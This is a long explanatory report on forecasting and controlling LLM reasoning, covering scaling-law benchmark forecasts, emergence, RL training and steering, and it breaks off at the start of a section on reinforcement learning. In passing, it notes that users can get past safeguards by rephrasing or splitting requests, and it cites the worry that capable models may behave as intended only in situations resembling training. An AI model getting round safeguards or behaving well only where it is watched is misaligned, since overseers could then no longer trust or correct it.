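# Are the reasoning abilities of large language models predictable and controllable? The tests and the evidence

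## What the two claims mean and what would test them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many of these models can also work through reasoning tasks, which are problems in mathematics, logic, coding or planning that take several dependent steps to answer. People who build, buy or regulate such models want to know whether anyone can forecast this ability, before a model exists or before it attempts a particular problem, and whether anyone can deliberately set, direct or remove it. Researchers have tested both prediction and control, but "predictable" and "controllable" each cover several claims, and evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for another.

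### How a model learns to reason

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a developer runs an enormous body of text through the network. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect) so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. If the network gave that token probability p, its loss on the token is −log p. The pretraining loss is the average of this loss over text the network has not seen, and a lower value means better prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced by more than 100 independent experts, states that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers measure the computation used in training, called compute, by the number of arithmetic operations.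 The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions.

The later stage takes several forms. The one that matters most for reasoning is reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model and had it write 16 responses to each question. A rule-based program gave each response a reward for a correct final answer, and another for laying out the working and the answer in the required format. The algorithm then compared each response with its group:

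A = (reward of this response − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and responses with a negative A less likely. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every A is 0 and the question provides no training signal.

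Nobody graded the intermediate steps, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The responses also grew steadily longer, although the researchers had set no target for length. The working that such a model writes before its answer is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and a model that has learned to write long traces is called a reasoning model. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and stays dry until drowned. A model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and then made up reasons why the answer fitted. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line before it chose the coffee bean.

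### Scores and capabilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and a model's score on it is usually the share it gets right. Models normally pick their tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines a model's expected accuracy on a single problem as the frequency of correct answers over infinitely many attempts. The average of this over all the problems is pass@1, or ordinary accuracy.

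Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It can be far higher. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will almost certainly (99.4%) solve it at least once in a hundred. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) to draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute, for each problem,

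1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all failures. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The more obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues showed that on average it comes out too low. The formula assumes independent attempts, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, and it goes wrong when testers feed it the several test cases of one program as though each were a fresh attempt.

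*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns the questions on the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. With 100 questions and a score near 50%, its standard error is 5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either way. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without a detectable difference in generalized accuracy.

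A score also differs from a capability, which is what a model can do when testers use the best known methods to bring it out. Cognitive scientists make the same distinction between performance and competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of understanding other people's beliefs because she does not follow the wording of the question. Language models can similarly fail because of prompt formats or output limits. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, sampling or further training to overcome such obstacles, and the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends doing it rigorously to avoid underestimating what models can do. Sometimes a tiny change helps a lot. Bowman (2023) reports in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that just telling a model to "think step by step" could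 lead it to succeed on whole categories of mathematics problems that it otherwise failed.

Failing a test does not show that a model lacks an ability, and a single success is weak evidence that it has one, since it may have memorised the answer in training. Bowman seems right that good results on a well-designed test are much more reliable than bad ones. Testers can only put a lower bound on a capability, because somebody may later find a better prompt. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that benchmark results often stand in for an ability that nobody has defined, which leaves it unclear what a higher score means. A forecast of "reasoning ability" has the same defect if it does not name the test, the prompt and the number of attempts, because nobody could tell whether it had failed.

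### Where the question came from

The modern form of the puzzle dates from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They observed that pretraining loss fell so smoothly as models, data and compute grew that developers could plan investments around it, while particular skills appeared without warning. Their best-known example was three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Every model below 6 billion parameters (another word for weights) got under 1% of the sums right. At 13 billion the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. Researchers call this pattern emergence. Ganguli and colleagues compared it to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a given day, because performance on any one task, a tiny part of what a model does, can change quickly while overall performance changes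 slowly. They worried that predictable loss would keep attracting investment even though it was hard to foresee what skills the resulting models would have.

A year later Bowman, of New York University and Anthropic, made the point more bluntly and extended it to control. OpenAI had forecast a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together took about 0.1% of the resources of the final one, but Bowman wrote that a laboratory paying for a bigger model was still buying a "mystery box". Professional forecasters had also done badly. In a competition that opened in summer 2021, the results after one year beat the consensus forecast for 2024. Bowman also held that no technique could reliably steer a model's behaviour. Prompting, training on human examples and RL all helped, but none could guarantee good behaviour in every plausible situation, and more capable models might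 learn to behave as intended only in circumstances that resembled their training. Both papers reflect what researchers knew in 2022 and 2023, before reasoning models arrived, so later evidence is needed to judge how much of it still holds.

### Seven claims in place of two

Take a model that scores 60% on a benchmark of 500 competition problems. "Its reasoning is predictable" could mean any of the following:

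- A developer can say what a larger model, built the same way with ten times the compute, will score on average.
- A developer can say what this model will score after another month of reinforcement learning.
- The score will stay near 60%, or move by a known amount, if somebody rewords the problems or changes the format.
- Somebody can say whether the model will solve problem 212.

None of these implies the others. A developer might forecast the larger model's average to within a point without knowing which 300 or 400 problems it will solve. Rewording the problems could leave the average unchanged while the model fails some it had solved and solves some it had failed. Similar averages can also hide differences in consistency. NIST found that a set of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on a task of judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results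 varied less across repeated attempts at the same question on the table problems than on the logic task, so differences between questions accounted for a larger share of the variation on the table problems. A forecaster with a record of past attempts could therefore predict results on individual table problems with fair confidence, but could at best give a probability for many of the logic problems.

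"Controllable" also has several meanings. A user may want to set the amount of reasoning, for instance because long traces are slow and expensive. A developer may want to direct how the model reasons: the language of the trace, the method, whether the model checks its work. A regulator may care whether a developer can remove a dangerous reasoning ability from a finished model, or keep it out in the first place. DeepSeek's work shows that a developer can exercise one kind of control without another. Its researchers did not set the length of the traces, which grew by themselves during RL. But early traces mixed English and Chinese, and the researchers changed this by adding a reward for the share of words in the target language. Neither fact shows whether they could have removed the model's mathematical ability afterwards.

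### The standard for a prediction

Meteorologists have been checking forecasts for far longer than AI researchers have, and their methods apply well to AI. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group connected with the World Meteorological Organization, likens a forecast to an experiment, which isn't complete until its outcome is known. In a convincing experiment on predicting a reasoning score, the forecaster fixes the forecast before knowing the result, predicts well outside the range of the data used to make the forecast, gives an error range, beats a simple baseline, and reports misses as well as hits.

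Fixing the forecast in advance matters because a researcher who can see the answer can try another curve or benchmark, or leave out an awkward model, until the forecast looks right. The usual substitute is a held-out forecast, in which the researcher fits the curve without using some of the existing models, then tests it on them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted their curves for pretraining loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 to 134 million to check their choices, and kept models of 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit, for the final test. They warn that small errors compound when a curve extends beyond its data. Predicting a model that lies between two known ones is much easier, so any report of a forecast's accuracy should include how far the forecast extends beyond the data.

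An error range makes a forecast testable. If a forecaster issues a hundred ranges at 90% confidence, about ninety should contain the result. The ranges also need to be narrow enough to be useful, since a range of 5% to 95% will nearly always contain the result. Each range must also allow for noise in the score itself, such as the 10 points either way on a 100-question test.

The baseline is the part that AI papers most need to borrow. Meteorologists ask how much better a forecast is than one that takes no skill to make, such as the long-term average for the date or the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. For error measures on which a perfect forecast scores zero, the US National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* gives the formula

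skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. A forecast that does no better than the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse has a negative skill.

In an invented example, six models come out in order, each with ten times the compute of the last. One forecaster sees the scores of models 1 to 4 and notices that each is about 1.41 times the one before. Another draws the best-fit straight line through the same four scores. The baseline assumes that models 5 and 6 will score the same as model 4.

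| Model | Actual score | Growth curve | Straight line | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12.0 | 10.8 | |
| 2 | 17 | 17.0 | 18.1 | |
| 3 | 24 | 24.0 | 25.4 | |
| 4 | 34 | 33.9 | 32.7 | |
| 5 (held out) | 40 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 34 |
| 6 (held out) | 44 | 67.9 | 47.3 | 34 |
| Mean error on 5 and 6 | | 16.0 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| Skill | | −1.0 | 0.79 | 0 |

The growth curve passes within a tenth of a point of every past score, but its forecast errors are twice as large as those from assuming no progress at all. The straight line misses each past score by more than a point, yet it forecasts well. Two held-out models are too few to show that the straight line is better in general, and it could do worse on other data. The example shows only that a close fit to past scores doesn't guarantee good forecasts, so a paper that reports only the fit hasn't shown that its method can forecast. The choice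 of baseline can also make a method look better than it is. AI scores have mostly gone up, so "no change" is easy to beat, and a forecaster with a complicated method should show that it beats a straight line.

Leaving out misses makes a forecasting method look better than it is. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data on how task scores change with pretraining loss. They found a close fit to a linear trend, after a suitable transformation of the scores, in only 39% of cases. A reader who had seen only those cases would have thought the method excellent. Including easy targets can also distort the record. The Joint Working Group gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but nearly worthless. Tasks that every model already solves, or that none can, are similarly easy to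 forecast, and pooling them with uncertain ones can inflate the method's apparent skill.

### The standard for control

A simpler standard than control theory's formal definition of controllability is enough to sort most of the evidence on language models. A lever is anything a person changes to control a model, such as an effort setting, an instruction, an internal activation or the training itself. Under this standard, the tester must name the target behaviour before using the lever. A larger change must then produce a larger effect and leave other abilities intact. The effect must also hold on tasks not used to set it up, and survive a serious attempt to undo it.

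Naming the target before intervening rules out a common kind of false success. Almost any intervention changes something about a model's output, so a tester who chooses the target after seeing the output can usually find a change worth reporting.

Control requires a graded effect, so the output should change as the request changes. Suppose a user asks for 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens of reasoning. If a model writes 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000, the user can still control the length by correcting for the constant factor. If another model writes about 3,000 tokens each time, the user can't control the length, even though this model comes closer than the first on the largest request. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) uses the term miscalibration for too much or too little change in the requested direction, and distinguishes it from side effects, which are changes in things the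 user did not ask about. For example, a request for simpler language might also shorten the text. The study found that side effects were pervasive even in strong models, and that reinforcement learning aimed at the problem reduced the overall error but did not eliminate side effects.

The most worrying side effect of controlling reasoning is a general loss of competence. A method that shortens a model's traces by making it worse at everything has hardly controlled its reasoning, so testers also need to measure abilities they did not mean to change. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) evaluates methods that steer a model toward a chosen concept. Besides the intended effect, it measures fluency, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and safety, and it scores generalization separately. Some loss of performance may be acceptable if the tester reports it. DeepSeek,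 for example, found that rewarding its model for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance, but judged that readable traces were worth the loss.

How hard a tester should try to undo the effect depends on who else might want to undo it. If a company caps the length of reasoning to save money, the cap only needs to hold under ordinary requests. Removing a dangerous ability calls for a much harsher test, because somebody may work hard to get it back. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that users can still sometimes get past safeguards by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and that safeguards are easier to strip from models whose weights anyone can download. A low score may only mean that the test failed to elicit the ability, so a tester should try new prompts, more attempts and some retraining before concluding that the ability is gone.

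## Forecasting a reasoning score from smaller training runs

Before spending months training a large model, developers want to know how well it will reason. They usually train a series of much smaller models in the same way, which researchers call a ladder, and extend the trend in their results to the size of the planned model. This method works well for pretraining loss but is less reliable for scores on reasoning tests, and researchers disagree about how often it fails there and why.

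### Building the ladder and forecasting loss

The developer fixes the training text, network design and training method, then trains models whose compute spans several powers of ten, giving larger models more text. The developer gives every model the same tests with the same prompts, fits a curve to the results and uses it to forecast the score at the planned model's compute. Once the large model is trained, the developer compares the forecast with its actual score. Researchers who study the method usually forecast results that already exist but were left out of the fit, rather than fixing a forecast in advance.

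For pretraining loss the usual curve is

L = e + a/N^x + b/D^y

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. The constant e is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The term a/N^x is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and b/D^y is the extra loss that comes from limited text. The exponents x and y set how fast these losses shrink. The forecaster estimates all five constants from the ladder.

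Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so compute C is roughly 6ND. If the developer divides compute between model size and training text to minimize loss, both extra losses shrink at the same rate and the formula becomes a power law in C, with L − e proportional to 1/C^z and z = xy/(x + y). If x and y are both 0.3, z is 0.15, and ten times the compute removes about 29% of the loss above e.

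### Two routes from compute to a score

Loss alone doesn't show how many mathematics problems a model will solve, so the two-step method forecasts loss from compute, then converts it into accuracy with a second curve. Forecasters fit this second curve, usually a straight line or an S-shaped one, to the small models. The loss is often measured on the correct answers to the test questions rather than on general text. Meta used the two-step method for its Llama 3 models. The direct method fits the score to compute without using loss.

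OpenAI made the best-known early forecast of a score in 2023, for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It fitted a power law to smaller models and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate across a thousandfold gap in compute, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. OpenAI also noted that results on single problems could get worse with scale while the average improved smoothly. The forecast was an important but narrow demonstration. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* that OpenAI fitted only a subset of the problems and that its method did not predict the full set. Leaving out some problems is hard to avoid with this measure, because zero has no logarithm and small models may never solve the hardest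 problems.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, proposed a direct law that applies to a whole benchmark:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of problems the model gets right, C is training compute, and A and α are constants the forecaster fits separately for each benchmark. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards 0 and Q rises towards 100%. Q follows an S-shaped curve, climbing slowly, then faster, then slowly again as it nears the top. On multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some marks, the researchers first rescale the score to (Q − r)/(1 − r), where r is the score from guessing. With four options per question, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%.

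Suppose a model trained with 10^20 operations scores 20% and one trained with 10^21 scores 35%. Using natural logarithms, −log Q is 1.609 for the first model and 1.050 for the second, so ten times the compute multiplied −log Q by 0.652. Under the law, the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.652 again, giving 0.685. The forecast score at 10^22 operations is therefore exp(−0.685), or about 50%.

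Small errors in the scores change the forecast. If the first score had been 22%, the forecast would have been 48%, and at 18% it would have been 53%. An error in the second score has a larger effect, since 37% instead of 35% would have raised the forecast to 54%. Errors of this size are common on a test of 100 questions. Two models are also the minimum for fitting two constants, and a real forecast needs many more so that the errors partly cancel.

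### How close the forecasts came

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. The training text was 75% general web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. For the main test they used 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best use of compute, and fitted the law to models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 operations. They then forecast scores on twelve benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. For comparison they also fitted a broken power law, a more flexible curve that can change slope.

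The table gives the average absolute error, in percentage points, on six of the benchmarks and on all twelve together.

| Benchmark | Task | Direct law | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| LBPP | programming | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| HumanEval | programming | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag | choosing a likely continuation | 3.0 | 1.7 |
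| GSM8K | school mathematics | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Average of all twelve | | 2.0 | 2.5 |

An average error of 2 points is good. On the invented benchmark above, 6.7 times the compute would raise a model's score from 35% to about 48%, so a forecast of no change would be off by 13 points. But the average includes some easy forecasts, such as SciQ, a science quiz on which the large models scored above 90% and the error was only half a point. GSM8K, the only mathematics test of the twelve, had the largest error. The direct law's advantage over the broken power law is also small, since each was more accurate on six benchmarks.

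The evidence against the two-step route is stronger. On the same training runs, Krajewski and colleagues found average errors of 4.4 points when they predicted accuracy from loss with a straight line and 4.7 points when they used an S-shaped curve. The direct law's average error was 1.5 points in that comparison, slightly lower than in the benchmark-by-benchmark results. They attribute the two-step route's larger errors to compounding, because any error in the forecast loss carries into the second curve, which adds its own. Xu and colleagues also found the direct method more accurate, using different models. Their average error was 5.3 points when they forecast through loss and 3.1 points with a direct exponential curve.

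Krajewski and colleagues extended the law in two ways. The first version has separate terms for parameters and tokens, so that it covers models trained on unusually large amounts of text. Its average error on held-out models was 1.8 points. The second forecasts pass@k on programming problems and was off by 2.8 points.

These results hold for one training recipe. When the team trained on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics fell to around chance, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Each benchmark also had a minimum amount of compute below which the fits were unreliable, and the team excluded from the main fit any model that scored less than 5 points above chance. The published errors are averages, without calibrated error ranges. The models had only been pretrained, and later reinforcement learning can change a reasoning score a great deal.

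#### Sorting the problems first

A benchmark mixes problems that small models can already solve with others that only large models can, and one curve has to average over them all. Xu and colleagues, at ByteDance, therefore grouped the problems by how their difficulty changes with scale. They trained nine models, from 122 million to 70 billion parameters, and used the smaller eight to forecast the largest. Each small model attempted every problem 100 times. A problem's pass rates, in order of model size, formed its profile, and an algorithm put problems with similar profiles into clusters. For each cluster the researchers fitted

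y = g + (1 − g) × exp(−a/C^b − c)

where y is accuracy, g is the score from guessing and c lowers the ceiling to allow for faulty or ambiguous questions. The constants a and b here are new ones that set how accuracy grows with compute. The researchers discarded clusters with hardly any growth or an implausible ceiling, forecast the rest, and used another curve to convert accuracy on the remaining problems into accuracy on the whole benchmark.

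The average error for the 70-billion-parameter model was 1.55 points over eight benchmarks, and the largest was 2.7, again on GSM8K. The error on MATH, a set of competition problems, was only 0.8, so mathematics is not always the hardest subject to forecast. The two studies' averages don't show which method is better, because the studies used different models and mostly different benchmarks.

The clustering method needs more information than the direct law. Only 53% of the problems in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell into clusters that the researchers could extrapolate, so the forecast for the other 47% relied on the conversion curve. They calibrated that curve with results from existing models, which could include large ones from other companies. The method was also less accurate on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token.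 With clusters taken from the ordinary models, the average error doubled to 3.1 points, and the largest was 8.1 points, on a programming benchmark.

#### Measuring progress before the model can answer

Small models often get every hard problem wrong, so their scores are all zero and show no trend to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) replaced the score with a measure of how well a model predicts an expert's written solution. They ran the solution through the model and recorded statistics at each token, such as whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most likely choices. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right step when given the steps before it. The researchers combined ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 candidate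 measures, then chose among them by checking which extrapolated best within the early part of training.

They tested the method on a single 7-billion-parameter model, using its first 80,000 training steps to forecast its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The typical error (the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large misses) was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But one of the simpler methods did better on five of the ten benchmarks, by about 5 and 7 points on two of them.

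None of the ten was a reasoning benchmark. On six hard reasoning benchmarks, including olympiad programming and graduate-level science, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the new measure smoothly to about four times the compute, but did not forecast accuracy. They note that earlier work had not tested downstream scaling laws on such tasks. Published accurate forecasts therefore mostly cover school mathematics, short programs and general knowledge, and give little direct evidence about the problems that now separate the best models.

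The prompt also has to stay the same across the training runs. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) varied the number of worked examples in the prompt from 0 to 511 and fitted a law in which extra examples and extra compute both have diminishing returns. They fitted it to versions of two Llama 2 models, then used it to predict the scores of five other models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The predictions were off by 0.2 to 6.9 points on arithmetic reasoning, but for one model the prediction of the common-sense score was off by 26 points.

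### Tasks that do not follow a smooth curve

The twelve benchmarks in the Apple study are popular ones, and researchers tend to keep using benchmarks on which bigger models do better. Lourie and colleagues took a wider set in their 2025 re-examination of published results. Of 46 tasks, only 18 (the 39% mentioned earlier) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. They sorted the other 28 into five types:

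- inverse scaling, where better-trained models do worse;
- nonmonotonic scaling, where the score changes direction along the way;
- noisy scaling, where the score improves but scatters widely around the trend;
- trendless scaling, where loss and score have no visible relation;
- breakthrough scaling, where the score stays flat and then climbs steeply.

Even a smooth trend may not hold when researchers measure it differently. To compare models trained on different text, they need to compute every model's loss on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When the validation text was C4, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to reach good scores sooner. Switching the validation text to programming languages reversed that order, although the models were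 the same.

The setup of the test also affected the trend. Ten tasks appeared in two studies, and three showed different trends in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The two studies had formatted the task differently and offered different numbers of answer choices. One study found no apparent trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

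The 39% figure and Apple's 2-point average can both be right. Lourie and colleagues tested whether a straight line fit the scores after a simple transformation of the loss. This test counts every breakthrough as a failure, although an S-shaped curve can fit some of them. Krajewski and colleagues excluded models that scored near chance, and their training text included code and mathematics. A developer can expect a decent forecast on an established benchmark if the small models have begun to improve on it. On a new task, the developer would first have to establish that the scores follow any curve.

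#### Is poor tuning to blame?

*Small-Scale Experiments*, a later paper by Lourie and colleagues, partly explains the poor reputation of small ladders. They trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many different hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far each step moves the weights. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations per size, they could not make out the loss law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes every size equally lightly will therefore make the small models look worse than they should, which distorts the slope of the curve. Tuning the small models more thoroughly takes fairly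 little compute, since one run at a billion parameters uses as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

Tuning does not make distant forecasts reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted the loss law to independent sets of 128 runs per size. The curves agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it, because the sets gave very different estimates of e, the loss that no amount of training removes. The finding is also about loss, not benchmark scores. The 2026 paper still cites the 39% result and says that researchers often can't predict abilities in advance.

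#### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

If models with the same loss perform similarly on tests, a good loss forecast is useful even to a developer who can't translate it into a score. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plotted loss on ordinary text against loss on the correct answers to test questions for more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models at various points in training). Changing the training text moved the whole curve, but changing the model's size, optimisation settings or even basic architecture hardly moved it. Models that had trained on the same text and reached the same loss therefore also had similar losses on the tests.

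Lourie and colleagues take this to mean that, for a fixed training text, loss determines ability, which is more than the measurements show. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the probability of correct answers rather than accuracy, and accuracy doesn't always rise with that probability. One of their model families never beat guessing on a set of hard science questions, although its loss on the correct answers fell as the law predicted. Their tests were also multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense, not long calculations.

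Studies that did measure accuracy disagree. Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same text and found that models with equal loss performed alike on twelve datasets, regardless of size. Xu and colleagues found that smaller models could outscore larger ones at the same training loss on one benchmark. They also found that, on GSM8K, models trained with a gradually falling learning rate did worse at every level of loss than models trained with a constant one. Equal loss on the same text seems to be a good sign that similar models will perform alike, but it is not reliable for mathematics when the training schedule changes.

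### Sudden gains and the way of scoring

Breakthrough scaling, also called emergence, is the pattern in GPT-3's results on three-digit addition. It is the hardest pattern to forecast from a ladder because the small models may all sit on the flat part of the curve. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these sudden jumps result from how the tests are scored. In their view, the underlying skill improves steadily, but an all-or-nothing metric hides the early progress.

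Suppose, for example, that a problem takes 30 steps to solve. Assume that a model gets each step right with the same probability, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake makes the final answer wrong.

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 27.0 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

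Between the second row and the last, accuracy on each step rises by 9 points and the score rises by 70. In the first row, the model already gets four out of five steps right, but it would usually solve none of the problems on a 100-problem test. A tester who gave credit for each correct step, or let the model try each problem thousands of times, would see the progress long before the score rose.

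Taking logarithms has a similar effect. Under the same assumptions, −log of the score is 30 times −log of the accuracy on each step. If −log of the step accuracy falls as a power of compute, −log of the score does too, which is the direct law. This may partly explain why the law works, although Krajewski and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism. Real solutions are also messier than the example, because a reasoning model may notice a mistake and correct it.

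The scoring argument is sound as far as it goes, but later work found obstacles to forecasting that a gentler metric does not remove.

#### Probability that moves among wrong answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option. A forecaster who knew only that the correct option would get 0.4 therefore couldn't predict whether the model would answer correctly.

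Schaeffer and colleagues traced this loss of information through each stage of scoring on a benchmark of hard science questions. The model's raw probability for the correct answer rose closely with compute (a correlation above 0.75) on about 90% of questions. When they compared that answer with the other options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the share fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. The Brier score, a smoother measure that penalises a model for the probability it gives to wrong options, did not restore predictability. Averaging over many questions doesn't restore it either, because shifts among wrong options don't cancel out. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question, and the researchers offer only preliminary evidence that this is possible.

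The problem takes this form only in multiple-choice tests. A mathematics question with an open answer has no fixed list of wrong options, though a model may still settle on a particular wrong answer.

#### Thresholds in loss

Du and colleagues found that some scores stay flat until a model's loss drops below a certain level. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of their twelve datasets. The other four were two sets of school mathematics problems and two sets of examination questions. On these, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all performed no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold still appeared when the researchers repeated the analysis for the two examination sets using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score.

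If every model in a ladder had a loss above 2.2, the developer couldn't predict the later improvement from their scores, however carefully they fitted the curve. For example, nearly all of the 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained stayed close to chance on those four datasets. A developer who knew the threshold could estimate the compute needed to reach it, because loss is predictable. But somebody has to train a model past the threshold to find out where it is. The value of 2.2 is also specific to one mixture of text and one tokenizer, so other developers can't simply adopt it.

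#### Luck in training

Every training run begins with random weights and takes its text in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Ladders usually have one run per size, which is harmless if the seed makes little difference. To test this, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then gave them 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size. A researcher training one model per size could have seen either a smooth climb or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

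The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure based on loss, so the metric did not cause them. To test something closer to a real language model, they took a finished model of 500 million parameters, randomised parts of its final layers with 80 different seeds, and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with examination questions. With 10% examination questions in the mix, some copies scored near 0 because they had not relearned how to give a multiple-choice answer, while others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times the size all scored around or above 25%. The sudden change was largely in the ability to answer in the right format, so a jump in a reasoning score does not always mean that reasoning has improved.

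These results come from small models and partial retraining, and training a frontier model dozens of times to see how much its abilities vary would be far too expensive. If large runs behave this way for some skills, a single expected score is the wrong thing to forecast. Suppose 70% of runs acquire a skill and score 60%, while the rest score 0. The average is 42%, a score no run will get. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. Pretraining loss doesn't need two estimates, because it clustered smoothly around a single value across the 80 retrained copies, even though their examination results split into two groups.

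## Forecasting what reinforcement learning adds

Results from a series of small models of increasing size can forecast a larger model's score at the end of pretraining, but today's reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek's model gained most of its AIME score during that stage, and a forecast from pretraining compute alone would have missed it. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the run at 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or 3.75% of what DeepSeek used for pretraining. Researchers have since looked for a curve that relates scores to RL compute, and for measurements of the base model that predict how much RL will help.

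### How the training changes a model

RL proceeds in rounds. The model writes attempts, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct ones more likely, and the model writes its next attempts with the new weights. Because the model learns from its own output, rather than from fixed text as in pretraining, what it can learn next depends on what it already sometimes gets right.

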